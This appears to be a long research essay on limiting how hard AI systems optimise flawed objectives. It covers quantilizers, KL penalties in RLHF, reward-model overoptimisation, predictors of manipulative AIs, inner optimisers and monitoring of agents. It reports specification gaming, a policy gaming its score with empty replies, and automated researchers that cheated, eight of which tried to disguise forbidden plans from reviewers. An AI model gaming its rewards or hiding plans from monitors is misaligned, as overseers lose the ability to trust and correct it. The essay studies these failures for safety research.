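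Repeated decisions make the bound much weaker. If a quantilizer picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, a disaster that needs ten particular actions in a row can become 10^10 times as likely. Quantilizing once over complete ten-step plans would limit the factor to ten, but the agent would have to rank whole plans. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequential decisions, assuming that costs are independent, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

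The guarantee also requires hidden effects to be harmful or only mildly helpful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) studies cases where they are not. If half of a person's actions do 100 units of hidden harm and the other half do 100 units of hidden good, the person does no hidden harm on average, but a quantilizer with q = 1/2 might select exactly the harmful half. If hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If hidden harm is limited but hidden benefits are not, either imitation or outright maximisation has a better guarantee than anything in between.

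Taylor proved that quantilizing is optimal when hidden benefits are limited and hidden harm is not. The guarantee depends on the largest factor by which a strategy multiplies any action's probability, since all the hidden harm might lie in that one action. Among strategies with the same largest factor, a quantilizer achieves the highest proxy score. *When to use quantilization* notes that an agent that picks the single action with the best combination of score and ordinariness has no such protection, because it puts all its probability on one action. The post leaves open whether any important real task meets Taylor's assumptions. The task would have to need only a modest improvement on human performance, and the people demonstrating it would have to avoid any harms missing from the score.

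Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores. A car meant to reach a finishing line was scored for being far to the right, a hopping robot was scored for leaning forward, and a pinball player could collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, an ordinary reinforcement learner scored highly but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better. Copying only the top 1% of demonstrations was clearly better than plain imitation for the robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving and pinball. Only pinball met the conditions for the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey's networks learned an approximate one from a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations.

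### A limit on the average

Developers generally use a different method to keep a language model close to a base distribution. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. To discourage answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, they subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the language model's KL divergence from an earlier version of itself. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this penalty the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026.

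Because KL divergence is an average, a few outputs can become enormously more likely if the rest barely change. To see how far this can go, let training raise the chance of a bad event from p to s. The cheapest way to do so multiplies all the bad outputs by one factor and all the others by another, since any further change adds to the divergence. The cost in bits is

s log2(s/p) + (1 − s) log2((1 − s)/(1 − p)).

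If bad outputs start with probability p = 2^−20, about one in a million, a KL budget of five bits allows their probability to rise to at most s = 0.294. They become about 308,000 times as likely, an increase of 18.2 bits, which contributes 0.294 × 18.2 = 5.35 bits to the KL divergence. The other outputs become half a bit less likely, which subtracts 0.35 bits. A five-bit KL budget therefore permits the bad event 29% of the time, whereas a five-bit conditioning step permits it with probability at most 2^5 × 2^−20 = 2^−15, or 0.003%.

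| Chance of the bad event in the base distribution | Most that five bits of conditioning permit | Most that a five-bit KL budget permits |
|---|---|---|
| 2^−10 (1 in 1,024) | 1 in 32 | 60% |
| 2^−20 (1 in a million) | 1 in 33,000 | 29% |
| 2^−40 (1 in a trillion) | 1 in 34 billion | 14% |

If one event starts a million times rarer than another, conditioning keeps it a million times rarer, but a KL budget lets it become about half as likely as the other, because the permitted chance is roughly the budget divided by the event's improbability in bits. A developer relying on KL divergence alone would need a budget of about 0.0001 bits to hold the one-in-a-million event to 0.003%, and that would leave almost no room for improvement.

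Training doesn't have to use its budget this way. How it uses the budget depends on the scores. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best possible policy under a KL penalty is the base distribution with each output reweighted according to its score. If λ is the penalty per bit, each output's new probability is its base probability times 2^(score/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Conditioning is the special case in which all outputs that meet the condition have the same score and all others score minus infinity.

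In the example, bad outputs make up 29% of what the model writes if the reward model mistakenly scores them 18.7λ above everything else, and 97% if the error is 25λ. But if all scores lie within 5λ of one another, the best policy can make no output more than 32 times as likely, which is the same limit that five bits of conditioning gives. A bound on the average divergence does not guarantee this limit.

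### Rare outputs with enormous scores

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study unbounded scores. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They treat the proxy score as true value plus an error and ask how often the error is extreme. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decline. They prove that if scores under the base model are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the base model arbitrarily close to zero.

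The construction makes a very rare, very high score slightly less rare. Suppose the base chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and the policy raises it to 10/t. The average score then rises by about ten or more, whatever t is.

| Scores raised | Base chance | New chance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.22 bits |
| Above 1,000,000 | 10^−18 | 0.001% | 0.0004 bits |

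The more extreme the score, the less often the policy has to reach it and the less divergence it uses. If the chance of a score above t were instead 2^−t, the same rise of ten would take close to ten bits of divergence however large t was. When the high scores come from errors, the true value of the policy's outputs stays close to the base model's, because all but a tiny fraction of its answers are ordinary.

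Under slightly stronger assumptions, Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are heavy-tailed and true value is not, conditioning on ever higher scores eventually brings no improvement. An enormous score becomes far more likely to come from one enormous error than from real quality. The 2^b rule still limits the harm even then. If the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently light tails, the same procedure can raise true value without limit.

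To see which case is realistic, they tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and most of the score distributions looked light-tailed. They also searched automatically for high-scoring strings. If a policy produced the best string they found 1% of the time, its average score would rise by less than 0.03, with a divergence of 13 nats, or 19 bits. Conditioning would raise the average score much more for the same divergence.

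Light tails are reassuring only if the errors are independent of quality, and the paper accepts that they probably aren't. Experiments on RLHF had already shown that true quality falls under heavy optimisation, which the paper's theorem rules out for independent, light-tailed errors. A reward model that overrates confident prose might make its largest errors on answers that are confidently wrong. The paper also notes that training with a KL penalty may not lead to one of the catastrophic policies it describes, since other policies also score very highly.

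### Unlikely behaviour that an imitator cannot rule out

A low budget gives some protection if the bad behaviour is extremely improbable under the base distribution. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that it may not be improbable enough when the base distribution is a model of people instead of the people themselves. A person may be certain never to do something, but a model trained on a finite record of that person's behaviour can't be certain of that. If the trained policy does it exactly as often as the model predicts, the policy's KL divergence from the model is zero and its divergence from the person is infinite.

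Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. It considers every computable account of how people behave and gives more weight to accounts that a shorter program can express. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose an event that has never happened in the data but is simple to describe.
2. For each account of human behaviour, write a second program that behaves identically until the event happens and pursues maximal reward from then on.
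3. The second program needs only Δ extra bits, enough to describe the event, the reward, the search for a good policy and a target for how well it should do. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ of the original's.
4. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weight.
5. Once the event happens, an agent can switch to the reward-seeking behaviour for a total KL cost of at most about Δ bits, however long it then continues.

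If Δ is 30, the imitator may assign a one-in-a-billion probability to a lifetime of reward-seeking, even though nobody it learned from would ever behave that way. Five bits of conditioning would raise that probability to at most 1 in 34 million, whereas a five-bit KL budget would allow it to reach about 19%.

More data helps very little. It raises Δ by making the simplest event yet to occur more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The danger also depends on the premise that near-maximal reward is bad for people, which the theorem doesn't prove. Cohen and colleagues support this premise with earlier work on agents that seize control of their own reward.

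Their experiment used Mixtral, a language model, as both teacher and student. They trained the teacher to make the student's replies sound positive, as judged by a small sentiment model, in conversations of 256 tokens. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune, because either it had little effect once the teacher found a high-scoring strategy, or the teacher learned nothing. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits) per conversation.

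The teachers learned to send empty replies, because a silent student earned a neutral score of 0.5. After a few empty replies, the base model also gave more of them a high probability, so continuing added almost no divergence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated the untrained teacher better than the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget had less divergence per token, but empty replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. The paper therefore advises developers to watch the total divergence.

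Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps responding with silence in even one in 22,000 (about e^10) real conversations. They conclude that the trained teacher had probably moved more than 10 nats from real people while staying within 10 nats of the model. The result supports the claim that training can produce simple behaviour that an imitator has not ruled out. It does not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is simple, since silence is simple for other reasons. The theorem is about an idealised system that no computer can run.

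Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any sufficiently plausible model of the person. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. With high probability, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so a KL budget measured from it is at least as strict as one measured from the person. An action the person would never take then stays impossible. But the budget still limits only an average, so five bits could allow the system to do something 29% of the time that the person does once in a million. Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ensemble of ordinary models as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic.

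### Over-optimising a reward model

Kwa and colleagues had to explain experiments reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao and two co-authors. Measuring true quality with human judges would have taken too many labels, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimised language-model outputs against a proxy, and checked the results with the gold model. Under both reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

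For reinforcement learning, the gold score fits

R = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1, and R returns to zero at log d = α/β. The gains therefore disappear entirely at e² times the KL divergence of the peak. If quality peaks at 10 nats, it is back at its starting level by 74. Developers can't read the peak off the proxy score, which shows no sign of it.

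*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not eliminate the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original work varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect, so a developer cannot use the formula to work out how much further they could optimise with more data.

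*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds a stricter, chi-squared penalty. It averages the factors by which a policy multiplies each output's probability, instead of their logarithms, and so penalises a 308,000-fold increase far more heavily. Conditioning on a five-bit event multiplies the probability of every surviving output by 32, so its average factor is 32. A policy held to the same average can produce the one-in-a-million event at most about 0.5% of the time, compared with 29% under the KL budget and 0.003% under conditioning. The paper argues that its method is insensitive to the over-optimisation that can arise when a model learns from a fixed set of data.

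Another response is to change the score rather than limit the distance. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model so that it does not overrate unfamiliar answers. With an ordinary reward model, training without a KL penalty produced a policy that drifted far and performed badly, and adding the penalty helped a great deal. With the pessimistic reward model, the paper reports that the penalty was unnecessary. This fits the formula for the best penalised policy, in which a bad output becomes common only if its score is too high. However, the protection depends on how well the reward model has learned to be pessimistic, which includes training it against errors that nobody has found yet.

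A stricter limit can also give worse results. In tests on image generators, *iADD* (2026) compared methods at equal reward and at equal diversity of images. Adding a KL penalty made training more resistant to exploiting the reward, but the penalised version did not match the paper's own method, which has no such penalty. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many other forms of regularisation have appeared in the literature and then been dropped from the next generation of models, while the KL penalty has stayed in use.

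### Bits of information in the objective

All these methods limit how hard a system optimises a faulty proxy. A designer could instead try to supply a proxy good enough to maximise without limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a lower bound on the number of bits this takes. These bits measure information about what the designer wants, not the optimisation that an agent supplies.

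In the simplest case they analyse, each outcome is independently safe with a small probability ε, and a capable agent can bring about any given outcome with probability a. To make the agent's result safe with probability at least v, where v is greater than ε, the proxy must carry at least

(1/a) × [v log2(v/ε) + (1 − v) log2((1 − v)/(1 − ε))]

bits of information about the true objective. The bracket has the same form as the cost of raising a rare event under a KL budget. The factor 1/a appears because the designer does not know which outcomes will turn out to be achievable and has to identify safe alternatives for the others.

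If one outcome in 1,024 is safe and the designer wants at least an even chance of safety, the bracket comes to four bits. If each outcome is achievable one time in a million, the proxy then needs at least four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues reach astronomical totals for a coding agent by supposing that one outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the plan must cover millions or billions of outcomes. But they also say that the bracket scales with the number of bits needed to find some safe outcome, which can be tiny even when a full description of the outcome is enormous. Their totals therefore hold only if safe outcomes are extremely rare among possible outcomes.

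The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes, so that the agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not between groups. The factor 1/a then depends on how often the agent can achieve at least one outcome in a group. The paper argues that the factor stays large, assuming that similar outcomes are achievable or unachievable together. If a capable agent could nearly always achieve at least one outcome in some broad group, the factor would be close to 1 and the bound would require very little.

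Their last theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited optimisation. For any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy carrying at most that much information, and a strength of KL penalty, for which the agent does better on average than the best policy chosen without knowing either the environment or the designer's wishes. The theorem requires that some of the policies that look equally good without this knowledge differ in value. It proves that a suitable proxy and penalty exist but gives no method for finding them, and the guaranteed improvement may be very small.

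## How far actual language models fit the argument

The calculations about manipulated answers assume an idealised predictor that shifts its probabilities exactly as the evidence justifies and has no aims beyond accuracy. Real language models may differ from it in either respect. Researchers have tested whether models fit parts of this description, though mostly for other purposes.

### Inferring the author of a text

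A model can predict a hidden AI's writing only if it can infer from a text what kind of author wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues published an early sign of this ability in 2023. They gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "The future of AI", and it wrote a bland article about jobs and misuse. When they added "This article was written by" at the end, the model continued with "an AI writer". When they put the same words directly under the heading, without the article, it continued with "Sophia". The difference suggested that the model had inferred from its own prose that the author was an AI.

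They did not rely heavily on this sample. Feedback training might have made the model more likely to describe itself as an AI, and a byline at the end of an article might be typical of AI text. When they later repeated the test with the same settings, the model wrote something else.

They also changed the dates on newspaper articles and asked the model whether each one was authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. However, it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a story about snow in New York dated July. They tentatively concluded that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. Such a model can't supply research from 2050, but it also wouldn't predict forgeries by a future AI.

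A model might also treat an improbable observation as a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training data probably already contains many prompts. Suppose a model assigns a 10% probability to a text being a prompt, 1% to a manipulative AI having arranged it, and 89% to it coming from a natural world. After a ten-bit condition that a prompt or a manipulative AI can always meet, these become about 90%, 9% and 0.8%. The user would usually get the continuation of a prompt, which is less dangerous than a manipulated paper but no more useful. Developers have a commercial reason to train models out of this, but doing so would not by itself remove the other two explanations.

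Later models are much better at recognising AI writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 models on whether a person or an AI had written a document's prose and which had supplied its ideas. Accuracy on both questions together rose from 27% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 91% for Claude Fable 5.2. In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon misclassified one of 9,687 human documents as AI prose. Performance stayed high on texts published after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results.

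Results varied more between models when people had retold a model's ideas in their own words, the closest case to an AI that works through human authors. Fable 5.2 recognised the AI's ideas 98% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 64% and Gemini 4 Argon 30%. None of these texts came from an AI that was trying to deceive the model reading them.

Desai and colleagues also repeated the experiment with dates. For three leading models, changing every year in 190 documents to 2026 altered at most four verdicts per question, no more than asking the same question twice did. An ideal reasoner should think AI authorship more likely in 2026 than in 2010. But if a text's style supplies 20 bits of evidence, a few bits from the date will rarely change a yes-or-no verdict, so the result does not show that these models ignore dates.

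### Using a base rate

A model could have information about who wrote a document and still not use it when continuing the document. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a gap of this kind in six small open models, using German chat messages, news articles and textbook summaries. A simple classifier using the models' internal activations separated AI texts from human ones well. When the models were asked directly about authorship, their answers were often close to chance, and some rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Training the models as assistants made the answers worse on average.

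Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts came from an AI. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% changes the odds that a text came from an AI from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal observer's log-odds should rise by four bits. The base models' answers, converted from his units, moved by only 0.3 to 2 bits. After training as assistants, five of the six models moved by 5 to 16 bits, and the sixth by 1.7.

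The formula for manipulated answers assumes that the odds of a natural world fall by one bit for every bit requested. If a model's odds fell by only half a bit for each bit requested, a ten-bit request at a natural prior of 0.99 would carry a 24% risk of manipulation instead of 91%. If they fell by two bits, a three-bit request would carry a 39% risk instead of 7.5%. Laubrock's experiment concerned a stated base rate, not an improbable condition, and he warns that the comparison with an ideal observer is valid only if the model's scores are read as probabilities. The experiment is still a reason not to rely on the formula's exact figures for a real model.

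### Assistants as predicted characters

Most people now use models that developers have trained further to act as assistants. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether the predictor picture still fits a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a version that does, in which a model first learns to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

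Some evidence comes from odd side effects of narrow training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models trained on insecure code began to behave like a malicious character, and models trained on archaic bird names like someone from the nineteenth century. In its own experiments, models were trained on third-person stories about human characters. The stories gave no direct evidence about the Assistant, but the Assistant picked up traits from the characters it resembled.

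Language models seem to treat training data as evidence about who is writing, much as a predictor would. An ideal reasoner might start with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the author is malicious. If malicious authors are 100 times as likely as others to write insecure code, one example of it raises that chance to 9%, and a second, independent example raises it to 91%. Actual training does not follow this calculation exactly, but the calculation shows how ordinary examples can make a bad author likely without anybody asking for an improbable success.

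The evidence is more about characters than about the worlds they live in. Hubinger and colleagues argued that the two are hard to separate, because what people write depends on what is happening around them. They expected a model to represent an author's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant events. A model could therefore be good at inferring that an author is malicious but represent only vaguely whether an AI has taken over the author's world.

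The LessWrong version of *the persona selection model* lists as an open question whether models will stay persona-like as developers use more reinforcement learning. The answer depends partly on how far such training moves a model from what it would otherwise have written.

### What reinforcement learning adds

One can estimate how many bits of optimisation training adds by comparing a base model's success over many attempts with a trained model's success in one. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1 of 256 attempts and the trained model solves it in 4 of 5. Training has multiplied the chance of success by 0.8 × 256, or about 205, which is a gain of log2(205), or about 7.7 bits. To reach the same 80% chance by repeated sampling, the base model would need about 410 attempts and a perfect way of recognising a correct answer.

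*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models had been rewarded whenever an automatic check confirmed their answer. They did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts.

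In one training run, average success in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, a gain of 0.7 bits. The gain on some problems could be much larger than the average suggests. If success on a fifth of the problems went from 1 in 256 to 4 in 5 and the rest stayed the same, the average would also rise from 26% to 42%, but the gain on those problems would be 7.7 bits. Yue and colleagues' breakdown of one test shows fewer problems with success rates around 10% or 20% after training, and more with rates near 100%. Going from 10% to 100% would be a gain of 3.3 bits.

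The breakdown also shows that the trained model left more problems never solved than the base model did. Conditioning on a correct answer could not have this effect, because it would make success certain on every problem the base model could ever solve. This kind of training therefore does something other than conditioning, so the rule that b bits multiply any danger by at most 2^b does not automatically apply to it.

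Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made existing solutions more likely without teaching new ones. For two problems, they measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found them typical of the base model's own output. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions improved its results however many attempts it was given. The experiments used fairly small open models, and the conclusion may not hold for longer or different training.

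In reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts the finding but proposes a remedy, which is to choose and order the training problems in a curriculum. It explains that a model trained on its own attempts learns nothing from a problem it never solves. If the model's success rate on a problem is 1 in 256, it has about a 3% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If the rate is one in a million, the chance is 8 in a million. If practice on easier problems makes the model more likely to solve harder ones, it can improve by many bits in total, a few bits at a time.

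This resembles Wentworth's claim that imitation helps mainly when success was already close, but here the limit comes from a shortage of correct examples and doesn't involve a manipulative AI.

The number of bits measures how much more often a model succeeds, but not which ways of succeeding the training favoured. A small number therefore doesn't show that a model is safe. If a base model shows a bad habit in one answer out of ten, 3.3 bits are enough to make it appear in every answer.

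### An optimiser inside the predictor

The argument so far concerns manipulative AIs that the predictor describes. A more basic worry is that the predictor itself pursues an aim and predicts accurately because this serves that aim. Limiting the number of bits requested would then offer little protection, because such a system could give a manipulated answer even to a zero-bit request, whatever the natural prior was.

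In a 2022 discussion with Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, Paul Christiano distinguished models that optimise because they imitate people who do from models that imitate people because it helps them achieve some other goal. He thought existing language models were clearly closer to the first kind. It was much easier to get them to solve problems by having them imitate human problem-solvers than by making the solution to a hard problem necessary for predicting what people would write.

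He accepted that this could change, and thought the important question was whether it would change before models became superhuman. He regarded each stronger model that still fitted the first description as weak evidence that the change would come later. Since nobody had given a good argument about the timing, he thought it was more reasonable to start at 50% than to be confident that the dangerous kind would come first.

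Kosoy replied that a sophisticated agent could have a shorter description than an honest imitation of a person. The imitation would have to contain something like a complete model of a brain, which takes a very long description. The agent could instead work out much of what brains are like from evidence about the rest of the world, such as their evolutionary history. Suppose that training works roughly like Bayesian inference, with a preference for hypotheses that have short descriptions and do not take too much computation. If the agent's description were 100 bits shorter, the agent would start out 2^100 times as probable as the imitation. The imitation would catch up only if the data favoured it by 100 bits, which could not happen if both predicted the data equally well.

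She also had to explain why the shorter hypothesis would be an agent with goals and not just a clever method of inference. She answered that, in the theories she works on, forming beliefs at that level of sophistication cannot be fully separated from choosing actions. For readers who do not accept those theories, this is the most doubtful step in the argument. She expected the change to come before AI succeeded at any task that required equally sophisticated reasoning, but could not name such a task. She found it very plausible that the language models of 2022 had not reached that point, and said that some of her ideas were only a day old.

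Another participant thought that speed would matter more than simplicity. They argued that there are many simple ways to turn a large amount of computation into optimisation but few that work with a small amount, and a trained network has only limited computation for each answer. Kosoy replied that the agent would add little to the computation needed to model a brain, so only an extreme penalty on computation would exclude it, and such a penalty might also make the model generalise badly.

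Evidence since then fits Christiano's description reasonably well but does not settle the dispute. If assistants are characters that a model learned to simulate, their optimisation comes from imitation. Desai and colleagues found that a model's ability to name a text's human author depended heavily on its familiarity with that author. Opus 5.5 identified the writers of 92% of stories by authors it said it knew well and none of the 91 stories by unknown authors. That looks more like learning from a person's writing than deducing what people are like from the rest of the world. But Kosoy's argument concerns more capable systems, and it is hard to say what result would count against it without a definite milestone.

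### Careful conditioning and ordinary feedback

Even if a model is a good predictor, a developer needs a reason to condition it carefully instead of training it with feedback as usual. One critic of the proposal argued that the advantage would have to come from knowing exactly which condition a prompt imposes. Users who try many prompts and keep the one with the best-looking answers are selecting for appearances, as feedback training does. Choosing the best of 1,024 prompts this way can apply up to ten bits of selection, and the user may not know what the winning prompt made the model infer.

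The critic thought it would be hard to know what a prompt makes a model infer, and that careful conditioning also needs models to generalise in a very particular way. Models may have to understand that they are AIs, which makes it harder to keep them predicting people. Another objection was about timing. Suppose a feedback-trained model could already make safety research ten times faster. If careful conditioning got less out of the same model, its supporters would have to wait for a larger model to do equally useful work, and the larger model would be more dangerous.

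A defender of the approach agreed with most of this for the models of the time. But he expected developers to build larger models anyway, and thought feedback training would become riskier as models became able to deceive their trainers. On this view, it is worth understanding how predictors go wrong even if nobody uses them to obtain alignment research, because the same problems could appear in any powerful predictive model. The critic replied that using smaller models well would still be safer than waiting for larger ones.

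### Automated alignment researchers

By 2026, researchers were getting alignment work from AI more directly than by asking a model to predict a paper from a safer world. They gave a trained assistant a task and a way to measure success, and let it experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and invented facts.

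Five copies worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, and had another model check its code. It then trained the target model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The copies could build on one another's results. To prevent narrow solutions, the score combined three to five tests, and a method failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

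For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the automated researchers had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the researchers optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the automated methods, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the automated result was the best of about 150 scored methods. Taking the best of 150 independent attempts can supply up to 7.2 bits of optimisation. The later automated attempts also learned from the earlier ones, and noise in the scores made the winner look somewhat better than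 it was.

The experiment gives some idea of how often such a system tries to mislead its overseers. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these, the system resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. If methods with a disguised plan had always scored highest, one would have come top in about half of all batches of 150. But none reached the top three for any fault. The monitors may have missed better-hidden attempts, and Chen and colleagues note that their automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

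This approach scores each proposal with a real experiment, so it avoids conditioning on an improbable success but needs a result that can be measured. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research lacks a reliable test, and that both people and AI could overlook systematic errors in it even if no AI were sabotaging the work. Developers would then trust an alignment method that did not work. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to this kind of research, which is also the kind the conditioning proposal was meant to obtain.

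### Predictors as a check on agents

Some researchers still want to build systems that only predict, but to give them a narrower task. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studies a predictor that estimates the probability that an agent's next action will violate a safety rule, so that a developer can block the action if the probability is too high. Several hypotheses about the world may fit the data, and nobody knows which is true, so the predictor uses a cautious but still plausible hypothesis to bound the risk.

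As a simplified example, suppose three hypotheses have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the chance of harm under each is 0.01%, 2% and 80% respectively. The average risk, weighted by probability, is about 1%. A developer who considers only hypotheses that are at least 5% likely would use a bound of 2%, while one who also considers the third would use 80% and block the action. The second developer is safer but will block many harmless actions if unlikely hypotheses with a high chance of harm are common. Bengio and colleagues prove bounds of this general type and list problems that must be solved before the bounds can be used in practice.

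Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal, also from 2025, is broader. It describes a system with no goals of its own that forms theories to explain data and answers questions about them, with explicit uncertainty. People could use it for research or as a check on more agent-like systems. The disinterested predictor that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose belongs to the same line of work.

Checking an agent's proposed actions requires much less of a predictor than asking it for a finished solution. The developer asks what an action would probably cause, without telling the predictor to assume a rare success. A check that passes one proposal in eight supplies three bits of selection. The agent has to supply the rest, including any new ideas, so the method can help with alignment research only if somebody already has an agent capable of doing that research.
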